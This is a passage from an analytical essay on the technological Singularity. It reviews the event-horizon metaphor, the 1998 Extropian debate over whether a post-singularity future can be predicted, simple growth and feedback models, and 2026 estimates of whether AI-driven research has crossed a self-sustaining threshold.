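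In 1998 Vinge explained that he had wanted the word "singularity" partly to suggest a "wall" or "prediction horizon". He had in mind its use in general relativity, which he assumed had come from mathematics. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He repeated the analogies to mathematics and physics in Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. A singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics it is a place where the rules profoundly change. Nothing has to become infinite at a singularity, as he had told his commentators in 1998.

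Some mathematical singularities do involve infinity, and Yudkowsky had once offered one as an illustration. Suppose that machines as clever as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running at the new speed, they need only one calendar year to double it again, then six months, then three. The periods add up as

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4$$

so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. When Hanson criticised this in the email debate, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only as an introduction to positive feedback, and that the scenario wasn't plausible as it stood. An ordinary exponential curve, by contrast, is finite at every date, however steep it gets.

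Kurzweil's forecasts rest on exponential growth, so he had good reason to prefer a metaphor without infinities. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to criticism from the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he meant the event horizon, which he described as a place where densities are large enough to make it difficult to see past from outside. He said "difficult" rather than "impossible" because of Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that theory predicts black holes emit, so the metaphor again describes a limit on prediction, though a mild one. His physics is somewhat off, since a horizon can lie in empty space, and the average density inside a black hole of several hundred million solar masses is less than that of water. Light stays inside because of the curvature of spacetime, not because anything opaque blocks the view.

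Ten years later, *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) gave the comparison a more formal role. Amnon Eden, who led a research project on the subject, argued that every careful account of the Singularity combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He thought the event horizon explained discontinuity best, and he drew on two of its features: outsiders can't observe events inside it, and nothing that enters can get out. He placed the crossing at the point where superintelligence emerges, whether from AI or from people who have amplified their own intelligence. In support, he quoted Sandberg's remark that a tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination had let humans leave the other apes behind. That is a good reason to expect large consequences from a small difference, but it doesn't show that they will be unforeseeable, because the apes couldn't have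 forecast even their own future.

Eden also held that the term seems to come from black holes rather than mathematics. This fits Vinge's column but probably not von Neumann's remark. "Essential singularity" is a standard term in the mathematical theory of complex functions, and physicists did not yet commonly speak of black holes when Ulam published the phrase in 1958.

The point of no return has since become more prominent. In Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who studies the stability of black holes, takes the horizon to stand for the achievement of a system that can improve itself autonomously. He doubts that anyone has built one, although Elon Musk and Sam Altman said in 2025 that humanity was at or past the event horizon. On his reading, human-machine integration could not count as crossing the horizon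 while people still did part of the improving. Defining the Singularity by integration therefore requires a different reading of the horizon, such as the one Michael Lorrey suggested in 1998.

### Lorrey, den Otter and Vinge

Lorrey wrote to the Extropians list on 16 September 1998, after Hanson had complained that Vinge's concept was too vague to discuss. He proposed that a singularity is the horizon of a person's vision of the future, not a destination. It seems to get closer as technology speeds up, but getting closer also amplifies people's intelligence, which should let them imagine more of what lies ahead. The horizon therefore recedes as they advance. Lorrey wrote that "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future" and that nobody will ever reach it.

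Lorrey drew a chart of advancement against time, starting from the observer's present. As the observer becomes more advanced, the curve of progress contracts toward the present, but the observer also sees further up it, and the two effects offset each other. The observer always counts as "human", and the "superhuman" always lies in the future. Lorrey's illustration was crude. He supposed that some people he called savages would find the internet culture of the list's members superhumanly incomprehensible, which would already put the members beyond those people's event horizon. The novelist Damien Broderick joked in reply that this was why others used such worshipful terms for them as "geek" and "nerd".

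A version of the unmarked crossing underlies the condescension. Outsiders judge that a group has crossed the horizon, while its members think of themselves as ordinary people with ordinary prospects. Lorrey also expected this to produce many civilisations, even within one nation, that couldn't understand one another and were divided by how up to date their members' software was.

Lorrey called his boundary an event horizon, but it behaves like the horizon at sea, which stays the same distance ahead however far one sails. A black hole's horizon does not retreat. A falling traveller crosses it, even though it always appears to be further down, as *The event horizon is near* points out. So an observer can pass a particular event and still always have more future ahead.

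His claim that greater foresight offsets faster change is also an assumption. Someone who can foresee the next ten important developments can see ten years ahead if they come once a year. If amplification lets that person foresee forty, but they now come once a week, the person can see only forty weeks ahead. Whether the horizon has receded depends on whether one measures foresight in developments or in years, and a planner might reasonably care more about years.

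A list member who signed himself den Otter replied the same day in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998). He took the emergence of superintelligence to be the beginning of the Singularity, which made it a real event at a fixed point in time, perhaps thirty years away. He thought this was a more useful way to use the word. He also rejected Lorrey's comparison between groups of people, because they are one species and share the same basic traits however large the gap in knowledge between them, whereas superintelligences would be like a completely alien form of life. He also doubted Lorrey's assurance that there would always be niches for people who fell behind.

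Lorrey and den Otter could both have been right, because they were talking about different things. Lorrey meant a person's prediction horizon, which moves with the person, while den Otter meant the first appearance of superhuman intelligence, which would have a fixed date if it happened. Den Otter's choice works better as a definition of the Singularity, because an event that can never happen is useless as a threshold. But his argument fits a separate machine more easily than a coupled system. The people in a coupled system would still be human in their bodies and much of their thinking, at least at first, so they would hardly be a completely alien form of life. A fixed date also requires superintelligence to emerge at a fairly definite moment.

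Vinge joined the discussion on 19 September and partly agreed with Lorrey, in a message included in the collection by Finney and colleagues. He accepted that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the term "singularity" for two main reasons.

One was the size of the change, which he thought very likely to be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" made it sound like the technological horizons of the past, which people could accommodate because human minds are naturally flexible. He allowed that augmented participants "might take it in stride". This concession is important for anyone interested in merging with machines, because many of the people affected on that route would be participants.

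The other reason was that a horizon suggests the same traveller exists before and after, and Vinge thought a large or fast enough change could make this untrue. He didn't think the metaphor suited the change from a four-cell embryo to a child, though one might argue that the embryo has simply been enhanced. He also had in mind the distributed computer systems that engineers were then designing, in which processes came and went easily. If some of those processes became as powerful as human minds, strange things would happen to the idea of a lasting self. He found it hard to describe this as "us" moving along to better things. The one advantage he saw in "horizon" was that it implied the change was ongoing.

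This argument has some force against the more extreme forms of merging, in which people copy or combine parts of their minds. It has much less against a scientist who uses excellent software but keeps the same memories and friends. Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in Hanson's debate, observed that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward", and proposed that even in the extreme cases people should drop the idea of a static identity and think of themselves as processes. That might console the person who is changing, but it supports Vinge's point, because a process that has become unrecognisable can hardly count as the same person having passed the event horizon.

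### Whether the far side is unknowable

A July 1998 message headed *Re: The Singularity* observed that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998, though Benjamin Franklin had at least thought of cryonics, the preservation of people for later revival. By this account, Vinge worried that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all, which is worse than predicting wrongly. Several commentators in the 1998 debate thought he had no good reason to worry about that.

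Vinge claimed that humans would understand post-humans no better than goldfish understand humans. Hanson replied that understanding depends on whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general, not on how far it ranks below another mind in intelligence. In his view, goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension. Humans have general language, and he pointed out that even some very stupid computer programs can take in most things if someone explains them in enough detail. If post-humans had new concepts of mind, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us, since researchers had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

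He added that humanity doesn't have an individual's limits, since groups already understand things and manage systems that no single member could. So he saw "no sharp horizon" ahead. He thought the future gradually becomes harder to predict the further we look, as it always has, and that new kinds of minds might make it somewhat harder.

Hanson's argument is especially strong for coupled systems, because their human members can speak to outsiders in ordinary language. Its weakness is that someone might be able to follow an explanation in principle but need longer than a lifetime to do it. *Re: The Singularity* accepts this and compares an unaided person to an early computer chip trying to break a code that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The answers would be out of date when they came, but the person would still have understood. In practice, though, understanding that comes after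 an event can't be used to predict it.

In the email debate with his colleagues, Hal Finney concluded that we might predict some aspects of post-human behaviour without coming close to appreciating post-human thought. He took the claim that we would be like insects to post-humans and asked how well insects actually do. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their behaviour embodies a model of the world, and on its own terms that model often works when applied to humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well living close to humans.

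This reply is clever but not very comforting, because a cockroach's model of people fails when they do something it can't predict, such as calling an exterminator. Natural selection also shaped that model over a long period, and people meeting superhuman intelligence for the first time would not have had that time to adapt.

Bostrom thought that people could predict much better than insects can. He objected to unpredictability partly because it is such a strong claim. It means that we can't know what the later world will be like, as well as that we don't know now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate the consequences of anything they did. He predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he thought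 economic reasoning could predict parts of their behaviour.

His most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". It holds that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and can therefore influence what the superintelligences value. Very advanced technology would then let them reshape the world to fit those values. So a forecaster could list the values that the most influential people are likely to have at the time, and work out which state of the world best satisfies each one. History would follow one of several tracks, each leading to one of these states.

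Bostrom conceded that the builders might give the superintelligence unintended values by mistake, and he gave no way to estimate how likely that is. He also conceded that even someone who knew what it valued might be unable to compute the result. For example, it may be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and harder to imagine what living there would feel like. He agreed that in that last sense post-humans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of what they do. The track hypothesis seems rather more promising for people who merge with machines, since their values begin as human ones. But it assumes that those values then stay the same, and Vinge's doubts about identity also apply to that assumption.

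The physicist Michael Nielsen used a more modest standard, counting a future as predictable if one can do better than assign equal probabilities to every outcome. By this standard, the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole was fairly predictable, though nobody was certain of the winner. One can also rule some things out. Special relativity makes it very likely that no intelligence, however great, will communicate faster than light. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can find new limits on far-off technologies without knowing what those technologies will be.

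Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting. Most people would like to know about politics, work and families after the Singularity, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about them. Twentieth-century science had shown how hard they are to forecast even within existing societies. His argument refutes the claim that people can know nothing, but someone who accepts the argument could still have no idea what life would be like.

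### Chislenko's Concept Horizon

The critics disagree about how much people can predict partly because they choose different things to predict. Chislenko wrote that every prediction has an observer who estimates selected quantities a certain time ahead. He thought published forecasts of population, weather or oil prices might be fairly accurate, but that such figures no longer captured the progress of civilisation, which depended on patterns of meaning and on social and technical structures that nobody could model well.

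He therefore preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity", because it implies an observer and allows many possible points of entry, and because its position is always elusive. He thought that most people had already reached this point and would go on finding the future about equally confusing, while large research organisations might build better and better models of the whole system. On this view, there need not be a single date when the future becomes unpredictable to everyone.

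Two distant observers agree about where a black hole's event horizon is, even if their educations differ. A Concept Horizon can lie in different places even for one person, who may know the date of an eclipse in the next century but have no idea what job their child will do. So when someone says the future has become unpredictable, it is fair to ask who is predicting, which quantity they want to know and how accurate they need to be. When Chislenko (1998) announced the published debate that November, he quoted a more dramatic description of the Singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

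His account is the most accurate of the 1998 descriptions of how foresight fails, and for the same reason it can't define the Singularity. If every observer has their own horizon, a society has millions of them, and most depend more on what the observer knows than on how intelligent anyone has become. For example, a person who stopped reading the news could bring their own horizon closer without any change in anyone's intelligence.

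### What Vinge conceded

Vinge noticed that the commentators in 1998 mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that a machine could equal a human. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that any mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way, perhaps slowly. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said that a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He retreated to a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different and less knowable than in the past.

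Vinge also described a superhuman that people might understand fairly well, one much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Something like an internal society, far more complicated than our own, would sort and correlate vast amounts of information below the level of the superhuman's conscious mind. The part at the top that made the decisions might not be much deeper than a person, although the whole would be more creative and competent than any person. Damien Sullivan similarly noted in the email debate that a human chief executive makes decisions on the basis of superhuman amounts of earlier processing. A person coupled to enough reasoning aids would fit Vinge's description too. Other people could talk to that person and understand many of the decisions, even if nobody, including that person, could follow all the work behind them.

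Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to stop others from thinking about what comes after the Singularity. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the future is unknowable, since speculation can save lives only if some of it might be right.

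By the 2005 talk, Vinge described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This claim is easier to defend than that of an opaque wall, but it also makes the Singularity harder to distinguish from earlier upheavals, since nobody who saw the first printing press could have foreseen most of what followed. Vinge himself listed the printing press, agriculture and fire as possible comparisons, and thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest.

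## Sudden break or gradual change

Speed might also set the Singularity apart from earlier upheavals. Printing took centuries to change Europe. If superhuman minds remade the world in a week, the event would be easy to date. People who expect such a sudden break tend to give human-machine integration a minor role, while several who expect gradual change see integration as the main way it will happen. A definition based on integration therefore depends a good deal on who is right about speed.

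### The case for a break

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine. In 1993, Vinge added a timetable. He expected the Singularity to come faster than any previous technical revolution, and he wondered what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the machines woke up. He thought developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. Each generation would run its trials faster than the last, as in his comparison with evolution.

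A break also requires machines to overtake people quickly. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) quotes Bostrom's 2002 claim that human-level AI leads quickly to greater-than-human AI, and that machines and people will probably be roughly matched only briefly. If so, the period in which a person and a machine together outperform the machine alone would probably be short too.

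In his commentary for Hanson's 1998 debate, Yudkowsky split the Singularity into a slow stage and a fast one. The slow stage, "Horizon", begins when the first transhuman, or a specialist who is transhuman in at least one area, starts to complicate history. Progress accelerates, societies come under strain, and the danger of war with nanotechnology grows. This stage can last a generation. The fast stage, "Transcend", begins when the transhumans write a "seed" AI, a program that can improve itself. Yudkowsky thought the seed could be far less intelligent than a human and that the whole takeoff might take a fraction of a second.

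On this view, integration is at most a preliminary step. People with good enough tools or implants might be the first transhumans, but they would mainly contribute by writing the seed AI. Yudkowsky presented the two stages as facts about every civilisation and gave no evidence for how long either would last. The division has some logic, though, because people who improve their tools have to build them, learn to use them and persuade others to adopt them, while a program that rewrites itself can skip most of that.

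Someone who defines the Singularity by superhuman intelligence could still date it to the slow stage, as long as the transhumans of that stage clearly outperformed unaided people at most intellectual work, not just in one speciality.

### What the growth equations allow

Some of the disagreement is about mathematics. Let $x$ stand for the level of intelligence or technology, starting at 1, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on the level already reached:

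$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^p$$

The exponent $p$ measures how much the present level helps to produce further progress. If $p = 1$, doubling $x$ doubles the speed of growth, and the solution is the exponential $x = e^t$. If $p = 2$, doubling $x$ quadruples the speed, and the solution is

$$x = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Any $p$ above 1 gives an infinity at a finite date, $t = 1/(p-1)$. If $p$ is below 1, growth continues forever but its percentage rate keeps falling.

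| Time $t$ | $x$ if $p = 1/2$ | $x$ if $p = 1$ | $x$ if $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

The three curves differ by less than 1 per cent a tenth of the way to the infinity. Telling them apart at that stage would require extremely precise measurements, and nobody can measure intelligence nearly that precisely.

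Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. The hyperbolic curve also becomes a straight line on a different scale. If $x$ is the speed at which a system works, then $1/x$ is the time it needs for a standard task. Since $1/x = 1 - t$, this time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. The same data can therefore look like a sudden break when plotted as speed and a steady decline when plotted as time per task.

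*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) shows how hyperbolic growth might start. At first, human engineers improve AI, so its level $A$ grows as $dA/dt = kIA$, where $k$ is a constant and $I$ is a fixed level of human intelligence. When $A$ reaches $I$, the AI takes over the engineering and the equation becomes $dA/dt = kA^2$. To illustrate this, Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, let it double every 18 months, and assumed that humans started 100 times ahead. AI then matches humans after about ten years and becomes infinite a little over two years later. Making the human lead ten times larger adds less than five years.

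Processor speed is a poor substitute for intelligence, and Kendiukhov offers the dates only as an illustration. The moment of parity is more informative, because it shows that even a model built to produce an infinity can pass human level smoothly. When $A = I$, the two equations give the same rate of growth, so somebody watching the speed of progress would notice nothing that day. A year later, progress would be nearly twice as fast.

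Kendiukhov also separates a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The weak one doesn't require acceleration, because AI that improved at a constant rate would still pass humans eventually. He also thinks that people and AI working together might start hyperbolic growth before AI matches people, because they may achieve more in cooperation than either does separately. His evidence is chess, where people working with programs had beaten both people and programs playing alone. The example is weaker now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner probably adds little.

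### Removing the infinity

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who took part in the 1998 debate, objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly. Equipment breaks, power fails, and people who are left behind may attack those who pull ahead. He gave no equation, but one can add resistance to the hyperbolic case like this:

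$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - \varepsilon x^3$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the strength of the resistance. While $x$ is small, the extra term has little effect. As $x$ approaches $1/\varepsilon$, the two terms cancel and $x$ levels off.

This removes the infinity but may not remove the suddenness. Suppose that one unit of $t$ is 50 years and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so that $x$ levels off at 1,000. It takes about 45 years to rise from 1 to 10, then only about 5 more to reach 900. This would be a sudden break for anyone alive at the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 instead, $x$ levels off at 10. It takes about 29 years to double, 22 more to reach 5 and another 15 to reach 9, which is more like an industrial revolution. So Benford is right that resistance rules out a true singularity, but whether the change is gradual depends on how soon the resistance slows the growth.

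Benford thought that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity, and that anyone who passed beyond our view would still need to deal with the rest of us to have any physical power. Vinge answered that superhumans would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure, and that some barriers people regard as immovable might be misconceptions.

World population is a real case of resistance overcoming accelerating growth. According to studies that Kendiukhov cites, it followed a hyperbolic trend until about 1970 and then departed from it. Sandberg explained in the 1998 debate that people have fewer children when they expect those children to survive and no longer depend on them in old age. Growth therefore slowed largely because of its own side effects, long before reaching any physical limit.

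### Feedback that stops short of a runaway

Feedback can also speed things up greatly without running away. Suppose that an improvement of size 1 in people's tools helps them find a further improvement of size $r$, which helps them find one of size $r^2$, and so on. The total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. If $r$ is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original improvement. If $r$ is 0.9, it multiplies the improvement by 10, and if $r$ is 0.99, by 100. From $r = 1$ upwards the total has no limit. Walsh describes the case of 0.5: if each generation improves by only half as much as the last one did, a system can improve itself infinitely many times without ever more than doubling its intelligence.

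The threshold at $r = 1$ is sharp, but a system that crosses it may show no sudden change. Suppose two research programmes have $r = 0.98$ and $r = 1.02$. Counting the original improvement, the first has gained 10.0 after ten rounds and the second 12.2. The first programme's total gain will never exceed 50, while the second's will grow without limit, but if each round takes a year, the two would be hard to tell apart after ten years.

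The length of the rounds also matters. If $r$ is 0.9, the first round takes two years, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the whole tenfold gain arrives within four years and then progress stops. If $r$ is 1.02 and every round takes ten years, progress has no ceiling but is slow. A change can therefore be sudden without being unlimited, or the reverse, and people who argue about "the intelligence explosion" often mean both at once.

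### The case for gradual change

Hanson challenged the assumption behind the hyperbolic curve. He described an engineer who works on making himself 1 per cent smarter, and who works faster as he becomes smarter. If each further 1 per cent is equally hard to find, his intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which is the case of $p = 2$. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If the difficulty of the next 1 per cent grows in proportion to his intelligence, his intelligence grows only exponentially. If the difficulty grows faster than that, his percentage rate of improvement falls.

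Hanson's examples were students and factory workers, who eventually gain less and less from further learning, and average IQ scores, which rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. His best example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades, yet the doubling had not sped up. In his words, "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder." He also argued that a one-time increase in thinking speed makes some kinds of work cheaper and so raises output once, which doesn't imply faster growth afterwards.

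Chip designers are close to what the integration thesis describes, since they do much of their work through software and use the results to build faster machines to run it. In the emails that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Damien Sullivan pointed out that each generation of chips helps engineers lay out and simulate the next. He doubted that engineers could have built the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, at least not in two years. He asked whether the next step, in which computers also supplied the ideas, would be explosive rather than exponential, and wrote "I don't see why." Finney was less sure, because computers might have been too weak so far to contribute much, and their effect might appear only beyond some threshold. Hanson could reply that even if computers came to dominate research, a doubling every two years might not be fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

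More objected that a superfast thinker would still need slower minds to cooperate, experiments to finish and somebody to provide the money. He compared this to businesses' use of computers, which visibly improved productivity only after decades, as companies reorganised their work around them. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a project spends 80 per cent of its time on thinking and 20 per cent on physical work and permissions, thinking ten times as fast makes the whole project only about 3.6 times as fast. No amount of intelligence can make it more than 5 times as fast unless it also shortens the other 20 per cent.

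More concluded that progress would accelerate, but not enough for a singularity: "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even a very advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference next to billions of augmented people and the corporations that organised them. That seems overconfident if the superintelligence could copy itself. His emphasis on augmented people also makes the Surge look rather like a Singularity by Vinge's definition, because billions of people joined to good enough machines might well outperform anyone without them. More was mostly denying the extreme speed that Bostrom called verticality.

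Chislenko, who preferred to speak of a Concept Horizon, no longer expected any single point at which development would speed up infinitely or break. He noticed that people kept changing the quantity they extrapolated, from population to energy consumption, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. People naturally watch whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He also doubted that hardware alone would do much. A program with the intelligence of a small insect, given a million times more memory and speed, would be "a lot of very fast insects". He did expect periods of increasingly fast growth in many areas, so his position allows for several surges at different dates.

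Walsh thought that AI would become superhuman within 30 or 40 years, but without a runaway. In his view, one of the strongest arguments against a runaway is that getting better at a task differs from getting better at learning. A program may learn to recognise speech without its learning algorithm improving, and people too find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general. He also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. People vary widely in intelligence, and advocates of a break seldom explain whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest one before the runaway starts. This is a fair criticism of models like Kendiukhov's, in which the growth law changes at human level because the modeller chose that threshold. An unaided person can still be the standard for superhuman intelligence, but growth needn't change when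 a system passes that level.

Vinge also considered how the break might fail to happen. In 1998 he imagined an essayist of 2050 explaining why there had been no Singularity, and proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. If so, hardware that doubled in power every two years would improve software by only a fixed amount each time, and exponential growth in hardware would produce linear growth in software. Vinge didn't claim that the Counterpoint was true, but suggested watching how people built very large systems. He would bet on it if they still relied on deterministic software engineering, and would expect the Singularity if they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology. Engineers now train large neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which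 looks more like the unpredictable methods he described.

Some gradualists see no distinct event at all. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe intelligence escaping the constraints of biology in "a continuous transition rather than a singular event". They date the start of this transition to when humans began making tools, about 2.5 million years ago. People model their surroundings, use the models to change those surroundings, and then need better models to cope with the changes. Farming, for instance, produced reliable food and then settlements, which needed storage, weather forecasts and ways to trade with strangers. Veitas and Weinbaum prefer "intelligence expansion" to Good's "explosion", and use it for both slow and very quick developments.

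This history of mutual dependence between people and tools is plausible, but it can't settle whether the change will be sudden or gradual. A loop that ran slowly for 2.5 million years could still speed up in one decade, as their definition allows. Like Engelbart's augmentation, a process that started with stone tools also gives no date for a Singularity.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that economists were projecting the human curve of progress into a period when it would no longer apply. He argued that once technology can raise intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. Positive feedback, as people from evolutionary biologists to marketers of competing technical standards know, speeds things up enormously and tends to push them to extremes. He expected nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-optimising programs to produce several sharp spikes.

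Yudkowsky was right that feedback changes the curve, and Hanson's evidence doesn't rule that out, because it comes from decades when people did all the inventing. But positive feedback with $r = 0.5$ only doubles the initial gain. Yudkowsky needed to show that $r$ would exceed 1 and stay there, and in 1998 neither he nor his critics had any measurements of $r$.

### Measurements from AI research

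Researchers now have some rough estimates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat AI research as a set of loops in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. They then ask by what percentage a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up further discoveries, counting every loop and holding outside inputs such as human labour fixed. If the answer is below 1 per cent, the growth rate falls towards zero. At exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and above that, the growth rate keeps rising without additional outside inputs. This percentage corresponds to the exponent $p$.

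They note that studies of traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, put it well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. That supports Hanson's reading of Moore's law. It also means Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because even a fully automated research process could slow if good ideas became hard enough to find.

For AI itself, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

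- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they put the ratio of their growth rates at 1.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They had almost no direct evidence for it.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** From data on how the index rises with computing power, they put this at about 6.5.

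So each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. To see how close AI is to that rate, they compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, with each gain compounding on the last, that is 9 per cent a point, less than the 15 per cent needed.

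The product of the three numbers corresponds to $r$. With these figures, $r$ is about 0.56 and $1/(1-r)$ is about 2.3, so for a given growth in people and computers, the loop would make algorithms improve a little over twice as fast as without it. But $r$ may well be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would put $r$ at about 0.28.

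This is an average, however, and the effect of each point could have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 19 per cent, and research would have crossed the threshold. Nobody has published data that would rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. The other inputs are changing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms improve, the return to research has fallen below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. The calculation is good evidence that $r$ has been below 1 on average, but weak evidence of its current value.

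Even if $r$ passed 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of research until the slower parts limit progress. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing needed for one of them. The total falls by nearly half, and after that only progress on the other step helps. Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity can at most double in speed. And AI progress might accelerate in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, while the rest of the economy changes much less.

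The kind of resistance Benford describes has also appeared. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms need more computing power before they become useful. If so, cancellations like these directly slow the loop.

Klainerman, writing in October 2026, distinguishes several kinds of self-improvement. The game-playing program AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, using a learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. The last two weaken Walsh's 2016 complaint that learning algorithms had never improved themselves, but Klainerman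 thinks they don't come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares the problem to making a living cell. Chemists can produce many of the components but can't get them to keep one another going. The comparison is a useful warning against judging progress by the number of components, though it's much easier for engineers to redesign software so that its parts fit together than for chemists to redesign a cell.

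### People inside the loop

Klainerman's standard excludes human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that holds the amount of human labour constant but doesn't require it to be zero. A laboratory with the same thousand researchers every year could satisfy it if better AI made them productive enough. A runaway could therefore begin in a coupled human-machine system, with people still doing part of the work.

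Rapid acceleration would be harder to sustain with people still in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour among the possible bottlenecks, for example if AI lacks the taste to choose good research questions. Adding more AI then helps less and less, because researchers can consider only so many results in a day. People who stay in the loop slow progress unless integration also makes them faster at whatever they still do. This gives some support to the view that the most abrupt change, if there is one, would come as people dropped out. It also suggests that a Singularity that still included people would probably be gradual.

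The value of $r$ measures how much each improvement helps to produce the next, not how integrated human and machine thinking are, so the sharp threshold at $r = 1$ is a poor place to put the beginning of such a Singularity. If everyone's brain were connected to a computer but people mostly used the connection for entertainment, $r$ could stay at 0.3. It could also rise above 1 without any brain connections, through the work of a few hundred engineers typing at ordinary keyboards.

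## Where a crossing point could be drawn

The crossing point is the level of human-machine integration at which the Singularity would begin. Since the strength of feedback is a poor measure of it, anyone who defines the Singularity by integration needs another. There are at least five candidates:

- Capability: the coupled system beats every unaided human.
- Share: machines do more than half of the thinking.
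- Control: further improvement comes mainly from the machines.
- Dependence: people can no longer do the work without their aids.
- Comprehension: unaided people can no longer follow what is going on.

Kurzweil has defined the Singularity both by machines' share of intelligence and by people's ability to follow technical progress, and the two definitions put the crossing point at different times. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the predominance of non-biological intelligence is "basically what we mean by the singularity". But in the questions and answers about his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the Singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He set the date at 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence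 today. Machines would predominate long before that, as soon as their intelligence exceeded that of humans. A billion is about 30 doublings, so if machine intelligence doubled every year, the two moments would be some 30 years apart.

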